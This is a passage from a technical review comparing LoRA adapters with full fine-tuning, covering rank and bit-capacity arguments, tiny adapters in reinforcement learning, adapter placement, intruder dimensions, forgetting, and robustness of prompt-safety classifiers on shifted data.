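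The theorem shows that suitable matrices A and B exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The proof computes them from the target's weights, whereas an experimenter has only training examples. Zeng and Lee explicitly leave optimisation and generalisation out of their analysis. The theorem also sets a stricter requirement than most tasks do, because the adapted network must copy the target on every input. A high benchmark score may need a much lower rank. In Zeng and Lee's tests with networks of width 16, adapters trained in the ordinary way had lower error than those computed by the proof's method when the rank was small.

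### The gap on programming and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared ranks on harder tasks than earlier studies had used. They trained Llama-2-7B, a long-superseded model, on a programming dataset of about 110,000 questions and answers. They put adapters on all the main weight matrices, swept the learning rate for each method, and set α to twice the rank, which they found crucial at high ranks. They tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The adapter scores are from after four epochs, while the full fine-tuning score is its best, reached after eight.

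| Method | Share of numbers trained in a square matrix | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.8% | 35.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.1% | 41.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 12.5% | 49.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 49.7 |

The two usual ranks score 14 and 8 points below full fine-tuning, while rank 256 matches it. Biderman and colleagues trained only one model per condition and tested it on 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of up to 3.9 points. There could still be a gap of a few points at rank 256. The gap at rank 16 is too large to be explained by this uncertainty, and higher ranks scored higher from the first epoch.

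The gap nearly disappeared on mathematics. Full fine-tuning solved 64.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 63.4% for LoRA at rank 256 and 62.4% at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues suggest that lower ranks were enough because mathematics problems in English are closer to the pretraining text than code is. On a mixed dataset of general instructions, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on three benchmarks, even at lower ranks.

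They also ran continued pretraining, in which the model trains on raw text from a field instead of questions and answers. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on HumanEval and rank 256 scored 22.4%. When the training text was web pages about mathematics, the best GSM8K score was 29.3% for full fine-tuning and 20.3% for rank 256. None of the ranks they tried closed either gap.

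### A high-rank update may not be a necessary one

To find out why adapters fell short, Biderman and colleagues examined the update, which is the weights after full fine-tuning minus the weights before it. They used singular value decomposition to split the update into rank-1 pieces, then counted how many of the largest pieces make up 90% of its squared size. During continued pretraining on code, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter at the earliest checkpoint they examined, after 250 million tokens, and it rose with further training.

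A low-rank adapter may still be able to do what full fine-tuning does, because the count measures the size of each piece of the update rather than its effect on the model's answers. Suppose the useful part of an update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix is a single rank-1 piece of size 10. Training also shifts every entry by a small random amount, typically 0.01, that has almost no effect on the task. The squared size of the useful piece is 100, and that of the random part is 4096² × 0.01², or about 1,680, so the random part makes up 94% of the total.

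Reaching 90% of the squared size then takes about 2,000 pieces, although the largest random piece is about an eighth as large as the useful one. A rank-1 adapter could still supply the useful piece. Full fine-tuning with Adam may well produce updates of this kind, because Adam moves every weight at each step, including weights whose gradients are tiny or mostly noise. Biderman and colleagues observed that adding small random numbers to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of piece sizes.

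The paper notes that full fine-tuning does not usually find low-rank solutions, but that such solutions may still exist. It analyses the update only for continued pretraining and notes that instruction tuning might produce updates of lower rank. The high measured rank is therefore weak evidence about the rank a task requires. The gap in performance between trained adapters and full fine-tuning is more direct evidence, though it can have causes other than rank.

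### From rank to bits

The argument from adapter sufficiency depends on how much information an adapter can hold. Its number of parameters gives a rough estimate of this, but its rank does not measure it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and measured how much the models stored. They found a maximum of about 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Several caveats apply when using this figure for adapters:

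- It is a maximum that models reach after long training. Fine-tuning runs are usually short.
- It comes from artificial facts, whose information content is easy to calculate. Real training data is harder to measure.
- It describes whole models, and an adapter's parameters may store more or less than ordinary weights do.

The figure also varies with architecture, training length and data quality. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models and gives a range of 2 to 4. A factor of two makes little difference to a rough comparison.

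Thinking Machines estimates how much information a training set contains by adding up the log loss over the first epoch, when the model has not yet seen the examples it is predicting. This total is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise the set, and it usually comes to about 1 bit per token.

Consider a rank-1 adapter on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each:

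- The adapter has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it can hold about 6 million bits.
- The answers contain 5 million tokens. At 1 bit each, they contain about 5 million bits.

Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter could therefore memorise this entire fine-tuning set. The figure of 1 bit per token counts only what the base model could not already predict. Without any prediction, specifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 would take 17 bits. Everything in the answers that was new to the model would fit in the adapter, so a match with such an adapter can't show that the skill was too large to have come from the training data. Learning a general skill may also take far fewer bits than memorising every example of it.

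The estimate only partly explains the results of Biderman and colleagues. A rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 40 million parameters and could hold 80 million bits, while their programming dataset has 73 million tokens. By this estimate, rank 16 had just enough capacity for the dataset and rank 64 had four times the capacity it needed, yet both fell well short of full fine-tuning. Either short runs leave most of the capacity unused or something else limited the adapters.

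The estimate fits continued pretraining better, because 20 billion tokens far exceed the 1.3 billion bits that a rank-256 adapter could hold. They also exceed the roughly 13 billion bits that the whole model could hold, so no method could have memorised all of the text. Full fine-tuning could still store ten times as much information as the adapter.

A better estimate would count only the information that improves predictions on new examples. Donoway and colleagues define such a quantity and divide it by the number of trained parameters to judge whether an adapter's size limits what it learns. *Bits That Count* reports that capacity limits measured this way predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning.

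### Reinforcement learning with a rank-1 adapter

The smallest adapters come closest to matching full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a policy gradient method. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of correct attempts more likely and that of incorrect ones less likely. At its best learning rate, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, as far as one can tell given the noise in such runs. The researchers chose a Llama model because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had already seen data in pretraining that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what a model learns during reinforcement learning.

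They had expected this match because the training signal contains so little information. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a reference answer can teach the model something. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and the only information from outside is whether the final answer was correct. The argument has three steps:

1. The update from one attempt is the product of two things: the direction that would make the attempt more likely, and a number called the advantage, which is positive if the attempt did better than the others and negative if it did worse.
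2. The direction depends only on the model and its own text. It contains no new information about which answers are correct.
3. All the new information is therefore in the advantage. If attempts are simply right or wrong, each one supplies at most 1 bit.

The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the signal was at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had almost ten times that many parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 19 times the maximum signal. Thinking Machines makes a similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, and predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result too.

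The true amount of information is usually lower, because a result provides a full bit only if the model had an even chance of success. If the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, each result provides 0.47 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing. Other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as methods that train the model to predict its surroundings, may extract more than 1 bit from each attempt.

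The same pattern appeared with Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set of problems. Models trained with adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same speed as the fully fine-tuned model, and all did about equally well on competition problems outside the training set. They also all began to write longer solutions in which they checked their work and went back to correct mistakes.

A match at rank 1 adds little to what the size of the training signal already shows. At most 320,000 bits of outside information reached the model during the MATH run, whether the experimenter trained an adapter or every weight. If that is too little to teach the skill, neither method taught it, and we can conclude this without training an adapter. If it is enough, the adapter had room for all of it. In both cases the adapter should match full fine-tuning as long as training works equally well for both methods,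 so the match tests optimisation more than prior knowledge.

It is also unclear whether 320,000 bits is a small amount. It equals 40 kilobytes, about the size of a 7,000-word text, and a useful mathematical procedure can be much shorter. But the signal arrives as verdicts on the model's own attempts rather than as a written procedure, so the model must already produce some correct answers for training to begin.

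### Reasoning with 13 trained parameters

To make an adapter's capacity a real constraint, an experimenter needs one much smaller than rank-1 LoRA. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA, which can go down to a single trained number. It uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix W, usually just two. The matrices P are small, random and frozen. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the adapted matrices in the network can share.

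One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, sweeping the learning rate at each adapter size and averaging over three seeds. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. This fits the argument that supervised fine-tuning requires an adapter to store more information, because it has to absorb the wording of the solutions along with whatever helps to solve the problems.

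Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of text. Anyone with the base model and the frozen random matrices could rebuild the improved model from those bytes, which are far too few to spell out how to solve word problems. This gives the capacity argument some support here. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses updates with TinyLoRA and uses their small size to prove limits on how much worse a trained model can do on new problems than on its training problems.

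It is less clear whether 13 parameters match full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Trained parameters | Average score | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.3 | |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The scores in the first and last rows come from another paper, so the adapters and their baselines did not go through the same training and testing. The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in these results but 76% in the experiment above, perhaps because the prompts or answer formats differed. The gain from 13 parameters is therefore either 4 points or 15, depending on the baseline. Two small competition sets, with 30 and 40 problems, account for 6.2 of the 9.8 points that 13 parameters added to the average.

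Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested TinyLoRA on ten models with a common set-up. They scored MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, mainly by average accuracy over four sampled answers to each problem. Reinforcement learning with 4 parameters raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning by 6.9 points, and 256 parameters raised it by 16.9. A rank-32 LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5, so the tiny adapters recovered 24% and 59% of the larger adapter's gain. The comparison includes no full fine-tuning runs, so it is unclear how much more a fully trained model would have gained.

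With the instruction-tuned version of the same model, even the rank-32 adapter gained only 2.9 points on MATH-500. Morris and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points from full fine-tuning on the same model and test. The two studies differ in how they sampled answers and how long those answers could be, among other things. But because the gains differ so much, much of the larger one may come from how Morris and colleagues tested the model before fine-tuning it.

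The results also depend on the model family. In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four trained parameters. Morris and colleagues had found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. They mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to get close to full fine-tuning. One would expect both patterns if tiny adapters bring out existing skills, since a model with more relevant knowledge would need less adjustment.

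Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the model may already have the knowledge and only need to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They present this as a theory and did not test it. All of their tasks were in mathematics.

Training does not always find the best values, even for an adapter with only a few parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which tries values for the adapter's parameters, scores the resulting model on a batch of problems, and uses the scores to choose the next values. With the same two-parameter adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 and Bayesian optimisation gained 7.1. With four parameters, the gains were 6.9 and 10.3. When a tiny adapter performs poorly, it may therefore have enough capacity but a poor optimiser.

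### Where the adapter goes

Two adapters with the same number of parameters can perform differently because they modify different parts of the network. Each transformer layer has an attention mechanism and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which processes each token separately and contains most of the weights. Hu and colleagues put their adapters mainly on the attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same.

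In Thinking Machines' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices (0.24 billion parameters) did better than a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices (0.25 billion). Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve results further. The pattern was the same in supervised training on a small dataset, in reinforcement learning, and on a Qwen3 model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Biderman and colleagues had also found attention-only adapters worse on their programming data at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

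Thinking Machines suggests a possible reason. Early in fine-tuning, learning from one example changes the model's predictions on another to the extent that their gradients overlap, and the layers with the most parameters contribute most to this overlap. An adapter on those layers therefore starts to learn in much the same way as full fine-tuning, unlike an adapter on attention alone.

Zeng and Lee's theory does not predict this problem. Their proof for transformers puts almost all of the adapters on attention matrices, so attention adapters can represent the target at a high enough rank. They learn less well in practice, which again shows that being able to represent a solution does not guarantee learning it. Zeng and Lee also show how much placement can matter in principle. If a network has random weights, training every layer except the first cannot make it match even a one-layer target,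 because the frozen first layer discards part of the input. Low-rank adapters spread over all the layers can match the target with far fewer trained parameters.

Placement may also explain some of LoRA's shortfall in the study by He, which tested T5 models on new examples of tasks they had trained on. LoRA scored 55.4, bottleneck adapters 58.4 and full fine-tuning 59.7. The LoRA adapters modified only the query and key matrices in attention, and the study suggests that LoRA learned these tasks less well because pretrained knowledge is mostly in the feed-forward layers. At rank 512 the LoRA adapters were large by usual standards, so an experimenter who looked only at their size could easily have concluded that the tasks required more new knowledge than an adapter can hold.

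## Equal test scores and different behaviour elsewhere

Suppose an experimenter uses good learning rates, equal training and a large enough adapter, and an equivalence test shows that the average scores of LoRA and full fine-tuning on one benchmark match within a small margin. The two models may still differ in which questions they get right, how they handle unfamiliar inputs and what they have lost since pretraining. The table lists where to compare them, using a model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems as the example.

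| Comparison | Example | What a difference can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | Problems in the training set | One method has memorised more |
| New examples from the same source | Other problems from the same collection | One method has learned the task better |
| Shifted data | Similar problems from another textbook, or in other wording | One method relies more on quirks of the training source |
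| New tasks | Physics questions that require calculation | The skill is more general under one method |
| Abilities held before fine-tuning | Common-sense questions, or ordinary text | One method has caused more forgetting |
| Agreement item by item | Which particular problems each model solves | The methods reach the same average in different ways |

Most claims of parity rest on the second row alone.

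### Agreement item by item

Suppose two classifiers label the same 100 prompts as safe or unsafe, and each gets 80 right. If they make their 20 errors on the same prompts, they agree on everything. If they share no errors, they disagree on the 40 prompts that one of them gets wrong. If their errors are independent, they will on average both be wrong on 4 prompts and disagree on 32. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40% of the prompts.

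The same is true of a fully recovered gap. Suppose a base model solves 50 of 100 problems, and the model with an adapter and the fully fine-tuned model each solve those 50 and 30 more. The adapter has recovered 100% of the gap, but the two sets of 30 new problems may have as few as 10 in common. We would expect much more overlap if both methods had brought out the same latent skill.

Two models trained by the same method can also disagree. Alderete and colleagues retrained one of their LoRA encoders with the same seed and settings. Because their software does not repeat its calculations exactly, the retrained encoder labelled 132 of the 1,709 test prompts (7.7%) differently from the original. An 8% disagreement between LoRA and full fine-tuning on those prompts would therefore not be evidence that the methods differ. An experimenter should check whether two models trained by different methods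 disagree more often than two trained by the same method with different seeds.

Methods can also differ in which training examples they fit. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A pair counted as contested if the judgements were heavily split, and as clean if about 80% or more of the people agreed. In four small encoders, full fine-tuning lowered the loss on both kinds of pair, but LoRA raised it on the contested pairs. With rank-16 LoRA on BERT, for example, the loss rose by 0.16 on contested pairs from one dataset and fell by 0.29 on clean ones.

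This could mean that full fine-tuning memorises the majority answer to ambiguous questions and a small adapter doesn't, or it could mean that the adapter learned less overall. Steele used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, which is normal for full fine-tuning but probably about a tenth of what LoRA needs. On the clean pairs, full fine-tuning lowered BERT's loss by 1.02, more than three times as much as LoRA did. The experiment therefore does not show that equally accurate models treat individual examples differently.

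### New directions in the weights

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two methods reach the same solution when they are equally accurate. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, with adapters of rank 1 to 64. They also examined Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code or mathematics, and LLaMA-7B models that others had trained to follow instructions.

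Like Biderman and colleagues, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output, and its singular value gives its size. They decomposed each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, then compared the output directions of the largest pieces using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An *intruder dimension* is a direction in the fine-tuned matrix whose similarity to every direction in the pretrained matrix is below a chosen threshold.

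A direction can be unlike every pretrained direction, even though together they span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of many of them. At width 4096, an equal mixture of all 4,096 directions has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, to each one. A random direction is also nearly at right angles to each of them, so adding a large rank-1 matrix with a random direction to a pretrained matrix creates an intruder dimension.

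Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruder dimensions among the ten largest pieces of each matrix. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, because it made small changes to existing pieces. LoRA produced many, at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to 256 in Llama-2-7B. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and its weights resembled those of the fully fine-tuned model. The number of intruder dimensions in RoBERTa hardly varied across five seeds. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruder dimensions.

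How closely the adapters matched full fine-tuning in accuracy depended on the task. On four of RoBERTa's six tasks, every adapter scored within about 1.1 points of full fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun-like blank refers to, full fine-tuning scored 65.8% and the rank-64 adapter 62.1%. On SIQA, which asks about social situations, the scores were 65.0% and 61.7%. These figures don't include a spread over seeds or an equivalence margin, so they show that the models were usually close but not that they were equivalent.

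### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss, during fine-tuning, of abilities the model already had. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when the training data is code or mathematics. Their adapters also learned less in several settings, which might explain why they forgot less.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this with their RoBERTa models, where the accuracies were close. They measured forgetting by how badly each model predicted hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six tasks. For the Llama-2-7B models, they measured forgetting by average scores on three tests of common sense and science knowledge, and again LoRA forgot less. The RoBERTa result is more informative because the Llama adapters of rank 16 and 64 were well behind full fine-tuning on programming.

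However, this advantage depends on LoRA's settings. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at a range of learning rates, the models reached similar accuracy but forgot very different amounts. At high rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Keeping α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also left accuracy about the same but increased forgetting in high-rank adapters. They ran full fine-tuning at only one learning rate, 0.00001, and a different rate might have changed how much it forgot too. Two experimenters could therefore both find that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in accuracy but disagree about which method forgets more.

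In the MNLI experiment, models with more intruder dimensions had forgotten more. The rank correlation was 0.97, while the number of intruder dimensions had no significant relationship with test accuracy. In the Llama-2-7B models, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. A high learning rate could have caused both the intruder dimensions and the forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also changed the intruder dimensions directly in the finished models. They took the largest one in each matrix and replaced the weights with

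W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)uσvᵀ

W₀ is the pretrained matrix, ΔW is the change made by fine-tuning, and uσvᵀ is the intruder piece. Setting λ to 1 leaves the piece unchanged, 0.7 shrinks it to 70% of its size, and 0 removes it. The table shows some of the results, with each change given as a percentage of the value before shrinking. Forgetting is how much fine-tuning increased the loss on pretraining text.

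| Model and training data | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
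| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that shrinking the intruder dimensions with λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by 4 to 33% across all 12 models they tested, and reduced accuracy by at most 2.7%. Stronger shrinking sometimes reduced accuracy much more. The rank-16 mathematics adapter lost 6.6% of its accuracy at λ = 0.5 and 15% at λ = 0.3, so its intruder dimensions contributed to its performance on the task. As a control, they shrank pretrained components of similar size in the RoBERTa models, and forgetting increased.

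This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting. They can't be the main cause of forgetting in general, because full fine-tuning has almost none among its largest pieces and usually forgets more. The experiment also shows that part of an adapter's update may do little for the task, which is another reason not to judge what a task requires by the size of the update.

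LoRA's advantage also reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks one after another, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. They retrained the small output layer for each earlier task before testing the model on it, so any remaining drop in performance came from changes deeper in the network. All the LoRA models got worse at earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest ranks declined fastest. Each new adapter had added its own intruder dimensions to those already there, so LoRA may forget less than full fine-tuning after one task but more after six.

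### Shifted data in prompt classification

Alderete and colleagues tested their prompt classifiers on three outside collections. WildJailbreak contains artificial prompts, many rewritten to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful, which test for *over-refusal*, and a smaller set of harmful prompts. The table compares the LoRA and fully fine-tuned encoders at their conventional learning rates. It also shows Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a model about twenty times larger that was given instructions in its prompt but was not fine-tuned.

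| Test | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | 90% interval for full fine-tuning's advantage | Prompted 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test set, accuracy | 82.6 | 84.6 | 1.2 to 3.0 | 76.8 |
| WildJailbreak, accuracy | 63.8 | 69.6 | 4.0 to 7.6 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat, accuracy | 79.1 | 82.4 | 0.8 to 5.8 | 80.2 |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts flagged | 37.9 | 27.1 | 1 to 20 | 2.6 |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts flagged | 89.0 | 92.7 | −0.1 to 7.5 | 94.7 |

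The intervals below the first row are calculated from the published means and standard deviations over 15 seeds. Full fine-tuning's lead nearly triples on WildJailbreak. Over-refusal is harder to compare because it varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points for LoRA and 8.8 for full fine-tuning. Comparing one run of each could easily give the opposite order.

Full fine-tuning also scored higher than LoRA on ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier assigns a higher danger score to a random unsafe prompt than to a random safe one. The scores were about 0.77 and 0.71 on WildJailbreak, and 0.92 and 0.87 on OR-Bench. ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold between safe and unsafe, so the choice of threshold cannot be the only reason for full fine-tuning's lead.

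These results come from the conventional learning rates, which were too high for LoRA. After the search for better rates, the two encoders were equivalent on the original test set, but Alderete and colleagues report only that score for the tuned models. The gap on WildJailbreak may have closed as well. This is plausible because, in the MNLI experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues, an excessive learning rate damaged the LoRA model's other abilities even when it did not reduce accuracy. But part of the gap may remain after tuning.

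Among the decoders that learned to write a reason after the label, LoRA and full fine-tuning matched on the original test without any tuning, and the match seems to extend to shifted data. On WildJailbreak, LoRA scored 69.0% and full fine-tuning 68.7%. LoRA flagged 29.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and full fine-tuning 34.2%, a difference well within the variation over seeds. But with nine seeds per method, the 90% interval for the difference on WildJailbreak runs from about 3 points in LoRA's favour to 3 points in full fine-tuning's, which is too wide to establish equivalence at a two-point margin.

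Small differences on the original test can also accompany much larger ones elsewhere. Adding reasons to LoRA's training raised the decoder's accuracy by 4.0 points on the original test and by 13.3 points on WildJailbreak. It also reduced over-refusal from 66.0% to 29.1%.

Neither method was consistently more robust. When Alderete and colleagues put the original test prompts in capital letters, full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder grew from 2.1 to 6.3 points. On the decoder with an added output layer, full fine-tuning led by 2.8 points before the change and LoRA led by 2.9 points after it.

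### Matches that extend, and a claim that restriction helps

There is some evidence from reinforcement learning that a match can hold on problems from a different source. In the larger Thinking Machines experiment with Qwen3-8B, the models were trained on a collection of problems called DeepMath, and adapters and full fine-tuning did about equally well on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Those two years contain only 60 problems, so a gap of several points could go unnoticed. The result makes a shortcut peculiar to DeepMath less likely, but because AIME tests the same broad skill, it does not show how the models compare outside mathematics.

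Some researchers argue that updating fewer parameters makes a model generalise better. In *S2FT*, Yang, Leng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples with LoRA, full fine-tuning and *sparse fine-tuning*, which updates a random selection of the original weights. Full fine-tuning fitted the training data best, but sparse fine-tuning did best on harder mathematics and on common-sense questions, and LoRA did worst on both. They then developed S2FT, a faster version of sparse fine-tuning that updates the weights of a few selected attention heads and MLP channels.

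Yang and colleagues report that S2FT beats full fine-tuning by 11.5% when generalising to other domains. This figure appears to come from MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers in eight areas such as writing and mathematics. S2FT averaged 5.27 on Mistral-7B, compared with 4.64 for full fine-tuning, and 5.20 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 4.75. These are relative gains of 13.6% and 9.5%, or about half a point each. Yang and colleagues took the full fine-tuning scores from another paper, so differences in training or grading could account for some of the gain.

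In one of their comparisons, two models with similar scores on the training task differed much more on another task. After training on arithmetic, Llama-3-8B scored 77.2% on arithmetic with LoRA and 79.6% with S2FT. On common-sense questions, the same two models scored 32.1% and 42.3%. Most of these questions offer between two and four choices, and guessing would average about 35%. The LoRA model scored below that, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format. Much of the ten-point difference may therefore come from formatting errors rather than lost common sense.

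Yang and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified network in which every layer only multiplies by a matrix. If a selected part of one layer learns the new task, the error on a different task is at most slightly larger than the base model's. With LoRA, the error is at least as large as the difference between the two tasks. But they assume that the selected part can hardly affect the outputs on which the two tasks differ. This assumption already rules out most of the harm that updating that part could do, whereas LoRA learns its directions without any such restriction.

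These results do not support a general rule that smaller updates transfer better. LoRA and sparse fine-tuning both restrict the update, but in these experiments one did worse than full fine-tuning on distant tasks and the other did better.

### Which comparison bears on prior knowledge

Suppose an experimenter trains a model on 500 arithmetic word problems about shopping, and its accuracy on new shopping problems rises from 40% to 80%. The training may have brought out a general arithmetic skill the model already had, or it may have taught the model a shortcut, that multiplying the price by the quantity usually works. A small adapter could match full fine-tuning in either case, because learning the shortcut can be as easy for it as bringing out the skill.

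Testing the model on forms of the task it was not trained on distinguishes these explanations better. These could be problems about travel times, shopping problems that include irrelevant numbers, or problems in French. A general skill should raise the scores on all of them, while the shortcut should help little outside ordinary shopping problems. The gain over the base model on each form measures transfer, so a high score on the French problems is no evidence of transfer if the base model scored just as high.

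A broad gain still does not prove prior knowledge, because training can teach a general procedure, such as long multiplication, that works on numbers the model has never seen. The evidence is stronger when problems in the new form require something the training examples could not have taught. For example, English problems contain no French, so if training on them improves results on French problems, the model must be drawing on knowledge from pretraining, at least of how the two languages correspond.

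Training loss is less informative about prior knowledge, since a model can lower it by memorising. Forgetting is only indirect evidence. Little forgetting might suggest that the adapter merely gives access to a skill the model already had, but the amount of forgetting also depends on the learning rate and α.

The test is hardest to interpret when full fine-tuning has a narrow effect too, as in the prompt-classification experiment. Without training, the encoder scored about 51% both on the original test and on WildJailbreak, close to guessing. Full fine-tuning raised the first score by 33 points and the second by only 19. It also made the encoder flag 27% of harmless prompts that look harmful, as one would expect of a classifier that reacts to alarming words. LoRA recovered 94% of full fine-tuning's gain on the original test and 69% on WildJailbreak. (The untrained scores may understate what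 the encoder knew, because they come from asking which of two label words it found more likely.)

The adapter's size alone can't explain LoRA's narrow gain, since updating all the weights also produced a narrow gain. One possible explanation is that the base model had no general grasp of harmful requests, so both methods could only learn a shortcut. Another is that it had some grasp, but the shortcut was enough to predict the training labels, so neither method had to bring that grasp out.

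The decoder results give some support to the second explanation. With the same base model, prompts and labels, adding reasons to the training text cut LoRA's over-refusal by more than half, so the narrower result was not the best the base model could support. However, the reasons came from the 8B model, and the decoder could have learned something new from them. Over-refusal also fell from 66.0% to 44.3% in the control, where the reasons were borrowed from other prompts regardless of label and so contained no information about whether the prompt was harmful. It is hard to attribute this fall to the decoder learning which prompts are dangerous, but it may have learned something about safety in general from the borrowed reasons, or only become less likely to flag prompts.

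A broad gain is therefore stronger evidence that the model had prior knowledge than a narrow gain is that it had none. If the adapter and full fine-tuning both generalise poorly, the model may have had no relevant skill and the adapter learned a shortcut, or the model may have had the skill and the adapter left it unused.

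## Does a match show that the knowledge was already there?

Suppose a small adapter matches full fine-tuning within a tight margin, with well-chosen learning rates and equal training, and the match extends to problems unlike the training data. To conclude that the base model already had the knowledge, a researcher needs an argument with four steps:

1. The adapter matches full fine-tuning on the task.
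2. The adapter is too small to hold the knowledge the task requires.
3. The frozen weights therefore supply that knowledge.
4. What they supply is the knowledge itself, and not just parts from which training can build it.

### Tasks that neither method learns

A small adapter can match full fine-tuning even when the frozen weights contain none of the knowledge the task requires. If we fine-tune a model to predict coin tosses, for example, full fine-tuning gets 50% right, and so does an adapter with 13 parameters. With enough test tosses, the two methods are equivalent within any reasonable margin. The 13 parameters cannot hold a record of thousands of tosses, but that does not mean the frozen weights contain the results.

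The same thing can happen less obviously on a hard exam with four options per question, if the base model and both methods all score 25%. The share of the gap recovered is then zero divided by zero, which is a warning sign. A defender of the argument can count a match only when full fine-tuning clearly improved on the base model. This rules out the coin tosses, but it also limits the conclusion to the improvement. If the base model scores 25% and both methods reach 60%, the match may be evidence about the 35 points they gained, but not about the questions that both still get wrong.

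### A new rule that takes few bits

Suppose the training examples follow the rule "add 3 to every answer", so that the correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" is 7. The base model gets almost every question wrong. After training on a few examples, it gets almost every question right, and a tiny adapter would probably do as well as full fine-tuning. Yet the base model had no prior knowledge of the rule, which the experimenter may have invented for this test.

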